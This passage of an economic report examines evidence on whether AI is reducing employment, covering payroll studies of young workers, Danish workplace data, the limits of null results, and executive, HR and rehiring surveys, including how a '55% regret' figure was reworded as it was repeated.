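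Frank and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses contained more material exposed to AI got their first job sooner, and earned more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. This does not easily fit the second explanation. However, the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, and the pay figures are estimates.

In a related objection, the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes rising unemployment among young people both with and without degrees as a sign that AI is not the main cause. But some jobs that need no degree, such as clerk or receptionist, are also highly exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. Rising unemployment among non-graduates therefore does not rule out a role for AI, although it points to a weak job market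 for young people generally.

Remote work could also discourage firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Adjusting for it lowers the gap only to between 15.2 and 17.3 points, depending on the measure. The pattern also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, however, found that remote work explained much of the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires in data from online profiles and job adverts. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with ADP data, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires.

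Adjusting for events at each firm is harder. A company with falling sales, for example, may stop hiring for every kind of job. The study's earlier headline figures adjusted for such events. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, the adjusted estimates still pointed to a decline but became more sensitive to technical choices. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, acknowledges that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

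### A weaker pattern in national surveys

ADP's clients are larger than the average US employer and have more staff in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, to check whether the pattern holds nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, where the confidence interval includes zero.

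In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs fell behind by 7 points in the ADP data but moved ahead by 25 points in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explain part of this difference, so the payroll figures are more believable for white-collar industries than for the economy as a whole.

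Meng and Chen used a second survey, the monthly Current Population Survey, with data up to September 2026. They measured how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell below the level implied by trends for other jobs and older workers. The gap was about 2% from November 2022 to June 2025, though the survey is too small to reliably detect a gap below about 11%. From July 2025 onwards, the gap was about 12%. The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed over that time, while the number in other jobs grew by about 8%. When Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation and state equal weight, the later gap shrank to 2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

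### Similar declines in past recessions

Young workers in the same industries also fell behind after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Meng and Chen compared these episodes using the same kind of Census records as Tucker, for the 21 states with data throughout. The table shows their results, converted to percentages.

| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
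|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative loss in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row shows the difference between exposed and other industries for younger workers, minus the same difference for older workers. This figure is nearly the same in all three periods, so young workers can suffer a large relative loss without AI. It can also happen when firms stop hiring in a downturn, because young people depend more on new openings than people who already have jobs.

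Unlike the two earlier episodes, the current one did not happen during a recession. Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both earlier episodes, but this time it held steady or grew slightly. Across 30 comparison periods outside the 2007–09 recession, young workers' relative position usually changed by between −8% and +9%, so a 16% loss is unusual for a growing economy.

Even so, the loss may have more to do with sector-wide trends than with AI. Meng and Chen tested this by randomly shuffling the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, such as finance. About 12% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one, so the result would not be very surprising if young workers had done badly across whole sectors, regardless of each industry's exposure to AI.

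## Population studies that find no overall job loss

The 19% gap for young workers in exposed occupations barely shows up in total employment. Researchers have looked for job losses across the whole workforce in Denmark and the United States, and most have found no clear change. A null result like this, an estimate too close to zero to distinguish from no effect, is reassuring only if the study could have detected a loss of the size people worry about, and several of these studies could not.

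### Danish workplaces that encourage AI

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, customer support staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces reported whether they used chatbots and what their employer's policy was. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones, so strict labour law is unlikely to explain any lack of job cuts.

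About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use and 6% banned it. A firm's age, size, productivity and other recorded features explained very little of whether it encouraged use, so researchers could compare many similar firms that had made different choices.

People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. That gap existed before ChatGPT, so difference-in-differences removes it by comparing how much each group changed from November 2022. The table shows the largest effect that the data do not rule out two years later.

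| Outcome | Estimated effect | Largest effect not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and hours of chatbot users | None detected | 2% |
| Total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots | None detected | 2% |
| Early-career workers' share of jobs at those workplaces | None detected | A third of a percentage point |
| Jobs created or lost each month at those workplaces | None detected | 0.5% of employment |

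Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. They also found no effect in any single occupation, though those estimates are much less precise.

### What workers did with the saved time

Workers' tasks changed even though their pay and hours did not. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI where the employer provided at least one of a chatbot policy, tools or training, compared with about 8% where it provided none.

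Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved reviewing AI output or checking that its use met rules and ethical standards, and another 26% involved fitting AI into existing work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

If employees spend the time they save with chatbots on other tasks, the firm saves no wages, and any return has to come from the value of the additional work. Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure that value because their financial data on firms end in 2022. On this evidence, a firm that bought chatbots to cut its wage bill would not yet have saved on wages by the end of 2024.

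Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of these users to raise the average. Chatbots may have helped them into better-paid work, or people who had just changed occupation may have found chatbots especially useful.

### Young workers in Denmark

Early-career employment has fallen in several AI-exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing, as it has in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at other workplaces.

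Young workers held about 8% of jobs in the exposed occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The data rule out an additional fall of more than 0.33 points at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Since 43% of workplaces encourage them, their policies could account for at most 0.14 points of the overall decline (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of it.

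The Danish finding conflicts with the American study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which found about 9% lower junior employment at firms that had adopted AI. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, suggests that the two countries' institutions, the measures of adoption or the statistical methods could explain the difference. The measures differ a great deal. Hosseini and Lichtinger identified adopters from job adverts, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard counted a Danish workplace as an adopter if its staff said that their employer encouraged chatbots. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no decline where employers had bought their own chatbot system and trained staff to use it.

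Humlum and Vestergaard's method would miss a change that affects all firms equally. If employers without AI also stop hiring juniors because they expect to need fewer of them, youth employment falls in both groups of workplaces and the comparison shows no difference. They mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline, along with wider economic conditions. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that encouraging chatbot use doesn't lead a workplace to cut junior jobs, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect on young workers.

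### The American household survey

Most American studies that find no overall job loss use the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses it to track the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 9% and nurses rose from 5% to 6%, the mix would shift by one percentage point.

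The Lab's first comparison, published in October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market, according to the think tank Brookings. The mix of jobs had changed at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Lab's latest update, dated 14 October 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

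Computers eventually eliminated a great deal of clerical work, so the comparison with them is less reassuring than it sounds. A similar pace in the first few years is consistent with AI having either no effect or an effect as large and slow as the computer's.

Bharat Chandar, one of the three economists who wrote the ADP payroll study, had earlier found little sign in the Current Population Survey that AI was affecting total employment. He still thinks the overall effect is small, but based on the payroll data, he now thinks AI may have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring.

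In their study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, a measure of how much of a job's work AI already covers, with the 30% who have none. The gap in unemployment between the two groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. According to Fortune (2026), a July 2026 update again found no worsening, relative to other workers, for those whose tasks people often automate with Claude.

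The study could detect changes in the gap as small as roughly one percentage point. It would have detected a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%. But one percentage point of a group of about 40 million is 400,000 people, so the study could miss quite large losses.

The job cuts that employers attribute to AI, about 13,000 a month in 2026, are far below this threshold. Meng and Chen estimate that 45% of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, by finding a job or stopping their search. At that rate, the cuts would leave about 29,000 more people unemployed at any one time. Even if all came from the exposed group, its unemployment rate would rise by only 0.07 percentage points. The null result therefore can't show whether employers who blame AI for layoffs are telling the truth.

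Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out people looking for their first job, since they have no previous occupation to report. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. These young people entered the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. There was no such fall for workers over 25.

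Other studies using different comparisons reach similar conclusions. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less for the most exposed workers than for others. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no significant response in job adverts or layoffs in exposed occupations, although the American workers they surveyed put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average.

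### How much job loss the null results allow

In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen compare the survey results with an extreme case they call full conversion, in which every hour that AI saves becomes lost employment. Employed Americans in the surveys spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using AI, which saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Over the period that matches the Budget Lab's comparison, the savings were equivalent to about 36 hours for every 100 hours of work with AI.

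Suppose 1,000 clerks use AI for 10% of their working time. Their combined hours with AI equal the hours of 100 full-time clerks, and the time saved equals the hours of 36. If their employers turn all the saved time into job cuts, they cut 36 jobs, but they cut none if the clerks spend that time on other tasks, as most chatbot users in Denmark did.

Meng and Chen re-estimated two comparisons based on the Current Population Survey, using the Budget Lab's and Chandar's designs. The table shows their results applied to the 1,000 clerks.

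| Design and period | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, early 2022 to early 2026 | 10 jobs gained | 39 lost to 58 gained | 36 lost |
| Chandar, late 2022 to early 2025 | 6 jobs gained | 45 lost to 56 gained | 35 lost |

The best estimates are small gains, but both intervals include the loss of every job that the saved time could have made unnecessary. In the paper's units, full conversion of saved time into job cuts is 0.36, and the upper bound from the Budget Lab design is 0.39. The finding of "no significant effect" is therefore compatible with employers having turned anywhere from none to all of the saved time into job cuts.

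The results do rule out much larger losses, if Meng and Chen's assumptions hold. If every hour of work with AI had replaced an hour of paid work, 100 of the clerks would have lost their jobs, and both intervals exclude a loss that large.

The Danish data also can't rule out that employers who encouraged chatbot use cut hours by all the extra time it saved, because that cut would be below the 2% limit. Where the employer took no initiative, 41% of workers had used chatbots at work, compared with 76% where the employer encouraged it but did nothing else. If users save about 3% of their time, a figure Meng and Chen take from the Danish research, the extra 35 percentage points of use save only about 1% of total hours at those workplaces.

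The limit is tighter for young workers. Meng and Chen calculate that if only early-career workers had lost jobs, at most about a third of the saved time could have turned into job losses. This assumes that the extra users save as much time as the average user.

### The limits of the calibration

The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the relevant results. One check, which removed pre-pandemic employment trends, at first excluded full conversion, but no longer did so when they increased the number of random draws in the simulation from 499 to almost two million.

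The largest gap in the data is how many hours workers in each occupation spend using AI. Meng and Chen assume that these hours rise in proportion to observed exposure, so workers in an occupation with twice the exposure use AI for twice as much of their time. If hours rose just over 10% more steeply, the Budget Lab design would rule out full conversion. But across 22 broad occupation groups, hours rise much less steeply, which suggests that the null results rule out even less than the main calculation implies. The pattern in these group averages may not hold across individual occupations.

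The calculation also assumes that employment responds to AI the same way in every occupation, and that nothing else related to exposure affected employment. If people who lose exposed jobs move into less exposed ones, the measured gap would be larger than the actual job loss. The time savings are workers' own estimates, and the METR trial of experienced developers showed that such estimates can be badly wrong.

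Meng and Chen do not claim that full conversion has happened. To find out whether it has, researchers would need more precise employment figures and a measure of AI hours for each occupation they compare.

### How firms can cut jobs while the total stays the same

Suppose 100 companies each employ 100 support agents, and two of them replace half their agents with AI. The occupation loses 100 of its 10,000 jobs, or 1%, which is too small for most of these studies to detect. If the other 98 companies each hire one more agent, the net loss is only two jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, similarly suggests that AI could be creating "pockets of disruption" that are hard to see in national figures.

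If some workplaces cut jobs while others added them, job losses and job creation would both rise even if total employment stayed the same. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no such rise, but it could rule out only increases above 0.5% of employment a month, which would add up to about 6% over a year.

A growing total can also hide a decline in a large group of occupations. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They cite an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. The two organizations attribute the shortfall to slower hiring rather than layoffs, and name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

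The 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that growth from 2005 to 2019 would have continued. The fall of 700,000 is a simple count, though the starting month comes soon after a hiring boom. Neither figure shows how many of the jobs AI took over.

National employment totals are also of little use for judging whether replacing staff pays off. A company can save money by replacing its support team while the former agents find work elsewhere, or it can lose money on a failed replacement and rehire them. Total employment would be about the same in both cases.

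### Data from the chatbot years

The Danish records end in December 2024, when most AI used at work consisted of chatbots that answered questions or drafted text, and employees decided what to do with the output. By late 2026, the leading AI agents could complete about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Danish records also predate the job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 2026.

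Studies that find no job loss from chatbots are weak evidence about agents because the two save wages differently. A chatbot that saves each of 50 employees 15 minutes a day frees about one and a half full-time jobs' worth of time, but that time is spread across all 50, so the employer can't easily cut a position. An agent that handles a whole type of request can remove the work of particular employees. Support and data entry staff are more exposed to that kind of cut than teachers, who are also in the Danish sample.

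In 2026, most workers still use AI for only a small part of their job. Reported time savings rose from 1.6% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data because businesses first had to reorganise around them, according to a Brookings review of the research.

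The newest American data cover part of the period in which firms have used AI agents. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Fairlie and Wu expected any effect to show up in those months because most graduates enter the job market in summer and firms were using AI more widely than before.

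Graduate unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. These results are better evidence about current AI than the Danish study, but they cover only one summer. They also count graduates as employed if they take a café job because no firm is hiring junior analysts.

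## What executives and HR leaders report in surveys

Employment statistics show how many people work in an occupation but not why a firm hired fewer of them. Executives should know why, and since early 2025 central banks, universities, consultancies and software vendors have surveyed them about AI and jobs. The answers seem to conflict. Nearly all executives in the most representative surveys say AI has not affected employment so far, while many firms in vendors' surveys say they have already cut staff because of AI, and a third or more of those say they have rehired.

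### Four national panels of executives

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University each run the survey in their own country. The American and British surveys recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. Paid online surveys of such groups can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in research the paper cites.

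About 69% of the surveyed firms use AI in some form. Yet more than 90% of executives report no effect from AI on their number of employees over the past three years, and 89% report no effect on sales per employee. The average effect on jobs is small in every country, from a fall of 0.14% in Britain to a rise of 0.32% in Australia. These answers predate the largest wave of job cuts attributed to AI, which US employers announced between March and July 2026.

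Executives expect more change over the next three years. About 26% think AI will reduce employment at their firm, while 63% expect no effect. On average, they predict that AI will cut jobs by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%. American executives expect a 1.2% cut in jobs. British executives expect 1.4%, up from 0.8% in early 2025. British firms that foresee a reduction expect about two thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people. Only a small part of the British sample answered that question, but the result fits the American payroll records, in which reduced hiring explains most of the decline in employment among young workers.

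Yotzov and colleagues convert the 0.7% cut into 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. That estimate is probably too low even if the executives are right, because the average weights each country by its number of responses rather than its number of workers. A 1.2% cut would remove about 1.9 million jobs in the United States alone.

The answer categories also don't separate large cuts from smaller ones. Executives chose from five options, and the researchers counted any fall of more than 5% as 7.5%. A firm that plans to cut a third of its staff therefore counts the same as one that plans to cut 6%. If the 8% of executives who chose the "more than 5%" option expect to cut 15% on average, the overall figure would be 1.3% instead of 0.7%.

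Executives' past forecasts were informative but far from exact. In one set of results, firms that had forecast 10 percentage points more employment growth than other firms grew about 5 points more. Those forecasts covered total employment over one year, which is easier to predict than the effect of a new technology over three years. The survey also leaves out companies that don't exist yet, some of which may hire people to work with AI.

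Employees are more optimistic. About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions in December 2025 and on average expected AI to raise employment at their firm by 0.5%.

### Where finance executives expect the losses

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American finance executives around the end of 2025. Most came from a regular survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US mix of firms by size and sector, which gives these job changes due to AI in 2026:

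| Sector | Expected change in jobs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill services | −271,000 | −444,000 to −99,000 |
| Finance | −111,000 | −148,000 to −74,000 |
| Low-skill services | −62,000 | −209,000 to +86,000 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −58,000 | −124,000 to +9,000 |
| All sectors | −502,000 | −741,000 to −262,000 |

The total is less than 0.4% of the workforce, close to a third of the three-year cut that American executives predicted when surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues. Firms with at least 500 employees expect AI to reduce their staff by 0.7% on average, while smaller firms expect a slight increase. The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which firms answered, not for errors in executives' forecasts for the year ahead.

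The forecast is about three and a half times the number of job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If the executives were roughly right, most of the reduction happened without an announcement, as staff left and firms did not replace them. The executives may instead have overestimated the reduction, and the survey data can't show which explanation is correct.

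In the same survey, 44% of executives described work that AI had replaced or would replace, 50% said AI would replace nothing, and 6% were unsure. The 44% is not directly comparable with the 90% in the other survey who saw no effect on jobs, because the questions differ. The question behind the 44%, published by Duke University, asks about the "roles/responsibilities" of employees that "were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools". An executive who wrote "data entry" because clerks will soon stop typing invoices counts towards the 44%, even if every clerk keeps a job.

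### The Negative Exposure Index

To rank occupations, Baslandze and colleagues sorted these written answers into the government's 23 major occupation groups. For each group, they counted how many firms described AI as replacing work and how many described it as enhancing work. The Negative Exposure Index is the first count divided by the second, so a value above 1 means that more firms described replacement than enhancement.

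| Occupation group | Includes | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | Bookkeeping clerks, customer service representatives | 2.03 |
| Business and financial | Accountants, financial analysts | 0.83 |
| Computer and information technology | Software developers, programmers | 0.60 |
| Legal | Lawyers, paralegals | 0.47 |
| Production | Assemblers, machinists | 0.31 |
| Sales | Advertising agents, wholesale representatives | 0.30 |
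| Management | Top executives, financial managers | 0.14 |
| Architecture and engineering | Civil and mechanical engineers | 0.10 |

Office and administrative support is the only group for which finance executives more often describe AI as replacing workers than as helping them. Programmers come first in Anthropic's usage records, but the executives more often describe AI as helping developers than as replacing them. This is consistent with hiring at the large firms that adopted Copilot. They hired fewer junior engineers afterward but kept hiring experienced ones, and an executive could describe that as either replacing developers or helping them.

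The index shows the direction of the change but not its size, because a firm that expects to replace one clerk counts as much as a firm that expects to replace a thousand. However, for each additional occupation that an executive's written answer described as replaced, the firm's expected employment growth for 2026 was 0.43 percentage points lower.

When a firm mentioned both replacement and enhancement for the same occupation, Baslandze and colleagues counted only the replacement, which raises the index. If 30 firms mentioned only replacement of accountants, 50 only enhancement and 20 both, the index would be 50 divided by 50, or 1. Counting the 20 firms on both sides would make it 50 divided by 70, or 0.71. Office support would probably still come first, because its lead over the next group is large.

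The low score for managers is more doubtful because the respondents are managers themselves and may find it easier to imagine AI doing a clerk's work than their own.

S&P Global found a similar ranking. In November 2025 it added questions on AI to its regular global survey of purchasing managers, who expected a slight net loss of jobs over the following year. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) lists administration, office support, translation and customer service among the shrinking roles, along with manufacturing and production. New jobs managing AI projects partly offset the losses.

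### Cutting labour costs and productivity

Baslandze and colleagues also looked at which reasons for buying AI go with higher productivity. They calculated each firm's productivity gain as the change in revenue minus the change in employment that the executive attributed to AI, so a firm whose revenue rose by 1% and whose staff shrank by 0.5% gained 1.5%. They compared firms that rated a given reason as very or extremely important with firms that did not.

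| Motive for investing in AI | Difference in productivity gain, 2025 | Expected difference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop or improve products | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Reach or serve customers | +0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Reduce labour costs | +0.2 points, not distinguishable from zero | +0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |

This is weaker evidence against job cuts than it first appears. The 95% confidence interval for labour costs in 2026, calculated from the published standard error, is about −0.6 to +1.4 points, so it includes a gain as large as the one for new products. Cost cutting also mattered somewhat more at large firms, where most of the expected job losses are.

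Revenue per worker can also rise without any increase in profit. If a company replaces a $60,000 employee with AI and oversight that cost $60,000, its revenue per worker rises but it saves nothing. All the figures also rely on executives' own judgement of what AI changed. When asked directly about output per worker, they reported larger gains than their answers on revenue and employment implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue may come later, but executives may also overestimate AI's benefits, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

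Most firms in the survey had not spent enough on AI to replace many people. The median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee in 2026, enough for the AI support agent Fin to resolve about 260 contacts. Each human agent in the hypothetical support company handled 10,000 contacts a year.

### Job cuts and returns at large companies

Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or already using AI agents or other automation. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, and those with high returns on the technology were about as likely to have done so as those with modest or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, concluded that cuts may free up budget but do not create returns.

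Gartner reported that these companies had cut staff, but not that AI caused the cuts. The cuts may also have been small. Poitevin described them to Fortune as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts" (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). The 80% includes companies that cut 1% of their staff as well as those that cut 30%, so the comparison can't show whether larger cuts paid off better.

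Even a real benefit from job cuts could leave no correlation, if companies with poor results are more likely to make them. In this invented example, cutting staff adds 10 percentage points to the return at every company:

| Return on AI | Staff kept | Staff cut |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling companies | 0% | 10% |
| Healthy companies | 10% | 20% |

Suppose all the struggling companies cut staff, none of the healthy ones do, and the cuts raise the struggling companies' returns to 10%, the same as the healthy companies'. A survey would find no link between cuts and returns, although every company that made cuts gained from them. A survey could miss harm in the same way if mostly successful companies made cuts and their returns fell to about the level of the other companies'.

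Timing and definitions add to the uncertainty. Severance pay and installation costs come first, so a replacement that will pay back in two years still shows a loss after six months. Saved wages are the main benefit in the payback formula, but an executive who thinks of return as new revenue would leave them out.

Gartner's advice on what companies should do has the same weakness. Gartner reports that companies with better returns invest more in skills, new roles and ways for people to direct the technology. Those investments may raise returns, or companies with high returns may have more money for training. Gartner also sells advice on how to organise such work. Its survey is good evidence that cutting staff does not guarantee a return, but it can't show whether the cuts helped or hurt the companies that made them.

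### One survey of support leaders, several headlines

In September and October 2025, Gartner surveyed 321 leaders of customer service departments. It published the results several times over the following months, and the share of departments that seem to be shrinking depends heavily on the wording. Gartner (2025) first presented the survey as evidence that AI was not replacing service staff. Two weeks later, Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025) described a major change in the workforce. In April, Gartner (2026) added figures on layoffs.

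| What the leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They have reduced the number of agents because of AI | 20% |
| They have made layoffs in response to AI, or plan to by early 2027 | 31% |
| Staffing is stable while the department handles more customers | 55% |
| They are reducing headcount gradually as people leave | 63% |
| They expect to have fewer agents within 18 months | Over 80% |

The 20% covers only what had already happened, while the figure of over 80% covers expectations and includes hiring pauses and unfilled vacancies as well as layoffs. The 55% and the 63% total 118%, so at least 18% of the leaders gave both answers. Some of those who "are reducing" headcount had probably only planned to. Nearly all the departments were also changing the job, with 85% giving agents new tasks.

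The 20% is the most useful figure for a firm deciding whether to replace support staff because it covers cuts already made that the leaders attribute to AI. It represents about 64 departments, and Gartner did not report how many agents each one cut or whether the cuts saved money. Gartner (2026) has also predicted that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, but this is its analysts' forecast, not a finding from the survey of 321 leaders.

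### Surveys of rehiring

Several companies have since asked how often employers refill the jobs they cut. Careerminds, which sells software for mapping employees' skills, surveyed HR leaders, with results reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026). The recruitment firm Robert Half surveyed hiring managers. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, published its figures in *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). The assessment company SHL surveyed workers, as Hong reports in *‘AI rebounding’* (2026).

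| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR leaders who had made layoffs in the past year | 35.6% of organisations with AI-led layoffs refilled more than half the roles |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | US hiring managers whose organisations cut positions because of AI | 32% reinstated the same or similar roles |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US managers in HR | 32% of organisations that cut jobs to save money with AI rehired staff |
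| SHL, June and July 2026 | Workers in the US and Britain | 19.1% of Americans report that AI replaced them and their employer then asked them back |

The first three figures are similar but measure different things. A firm that cut 50 positions and restored one would count in Robert Half's 32% but not in Careerminds' 35.6%. In Careerminds' survey, another 32.7% of organisations refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, so its respondents report far more rehiring than Robert Half's. Personnel records are a better source for the rehiring rate because they show who actually returned.

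Rehiring does not always mean that the AI failed. In Robert Half's survey, managers could give more than one reason for rehiring. About 40% named knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, and 38% had needed more human checking than they expected, but 39% named higher customer demand. A firm that replaces ten people, grows and then hires three may still have saved money on the other seven.

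Careerminds asked more directly about money. It found that 30.9% of organisations reported that rehiring cost more than the layoffs had saved, 42.4% that they broke even and 26.7% that they came out ahead. So many organisations are unlikely to have had costs that exactly matched their savings, so "broke even" probably means that the HR leader saw no clear gain or loss. The answers are also hard to convert into a payback period. The layoffs had happened within the past year, so an organisation that truly broke even would have recovered its rehiring costs within a year and could go on saving the wages of anyone it did not replace. But the comparison leaves out AI fees and errors. It also seems to leave out oversight, which more than half of the HR leaders said was much higher than expected, according to People Matters.

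In a Careerminds survey, only 8.4% of HR leaders reported that the AI restructuring had delivered what it promised and that they would repeat it unchanged. The other 91.6% include people who would have given more notice or kept two more specialists but would still have made most of the cuts, so the headline that nine in ten HR leaders regret AI layoffs is wrong. When asked about the work itself, 66.1% reported that AI had taken over some of it successfully, 21.4% that it had fully replaced roles without operational problems, and 12.3% that the layoffs had created more problems than they solved.

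SHL's figure is the least believable. According to Fortune's article, 19.1% of all American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employers had then asked them back, though the headline presents this as a share of replaced workers only. Out of 160 million employees, 19.1% would be about 30 million people. From January 2025 to November 2026, US employers attributed fewer than 200,000 announced job cuts to AI. Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off American workers named AI as the main reason for their layoff. Workers don't always know why they were laid off, but that can't explain such a large gap. Some of SHL's respondents may have meant that AI took over a task for a while, or the sample may have included an unusually high share of people in jobs exposed to AI.

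### The origin of "55% regret"

Of 1,163 senior leaders surveyed for Orgvue in February and March 2025, 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted to wrong decisions about those redundancies. The survey covered organisations with at least 2,000 staff in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, or at least 500 in Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. Orgvue published the results that April in *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), which appears to be the earliest source for frequent news reports that 55% of employers regret replacing staff with AI.

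The 55% is therefore about 250 people, or 21% of those surveyed. Leaders who made wrong decisions about redundancies may have dismissed the wrong people, dismissed too many or acted too early, and some may still think that replacing staff was right.

The meaning changed as others repeated the figure:

- In May 2025, Shein (2025), in *‘We Acted Too Quickly’*, credited Orgvue and wrote that 55% of those who had laid off staff "now regret the decision".
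- Forrester, a research firm that competes with Gartner, released its forecasts for 2026 that autumn. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* attributed the 55% to Forrester, then presented Orgvue's survey as further research with a similar result.
- In 2026, The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* credited only Forrester and wrote that "55% of employers" had regrets, which drops the condition that they had cut jobs for AI.
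- Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* credits Orgvue and keeps the condition, but reports that the leaders called the cuts themselves the wrong decision.

Forrester most likely took the 55% figure from Orgvue, which published the same percentage months earlier, though Forrester has not publicly given a source. The two citations therefore probably refer to one survey. Forrester's public summary, *Predictions 2026*, does not mention the 55%. It predicts that employers will quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with many jobs returning offshore or at lower pay. This is a forecast, as is Gartner's figure on rehiring.

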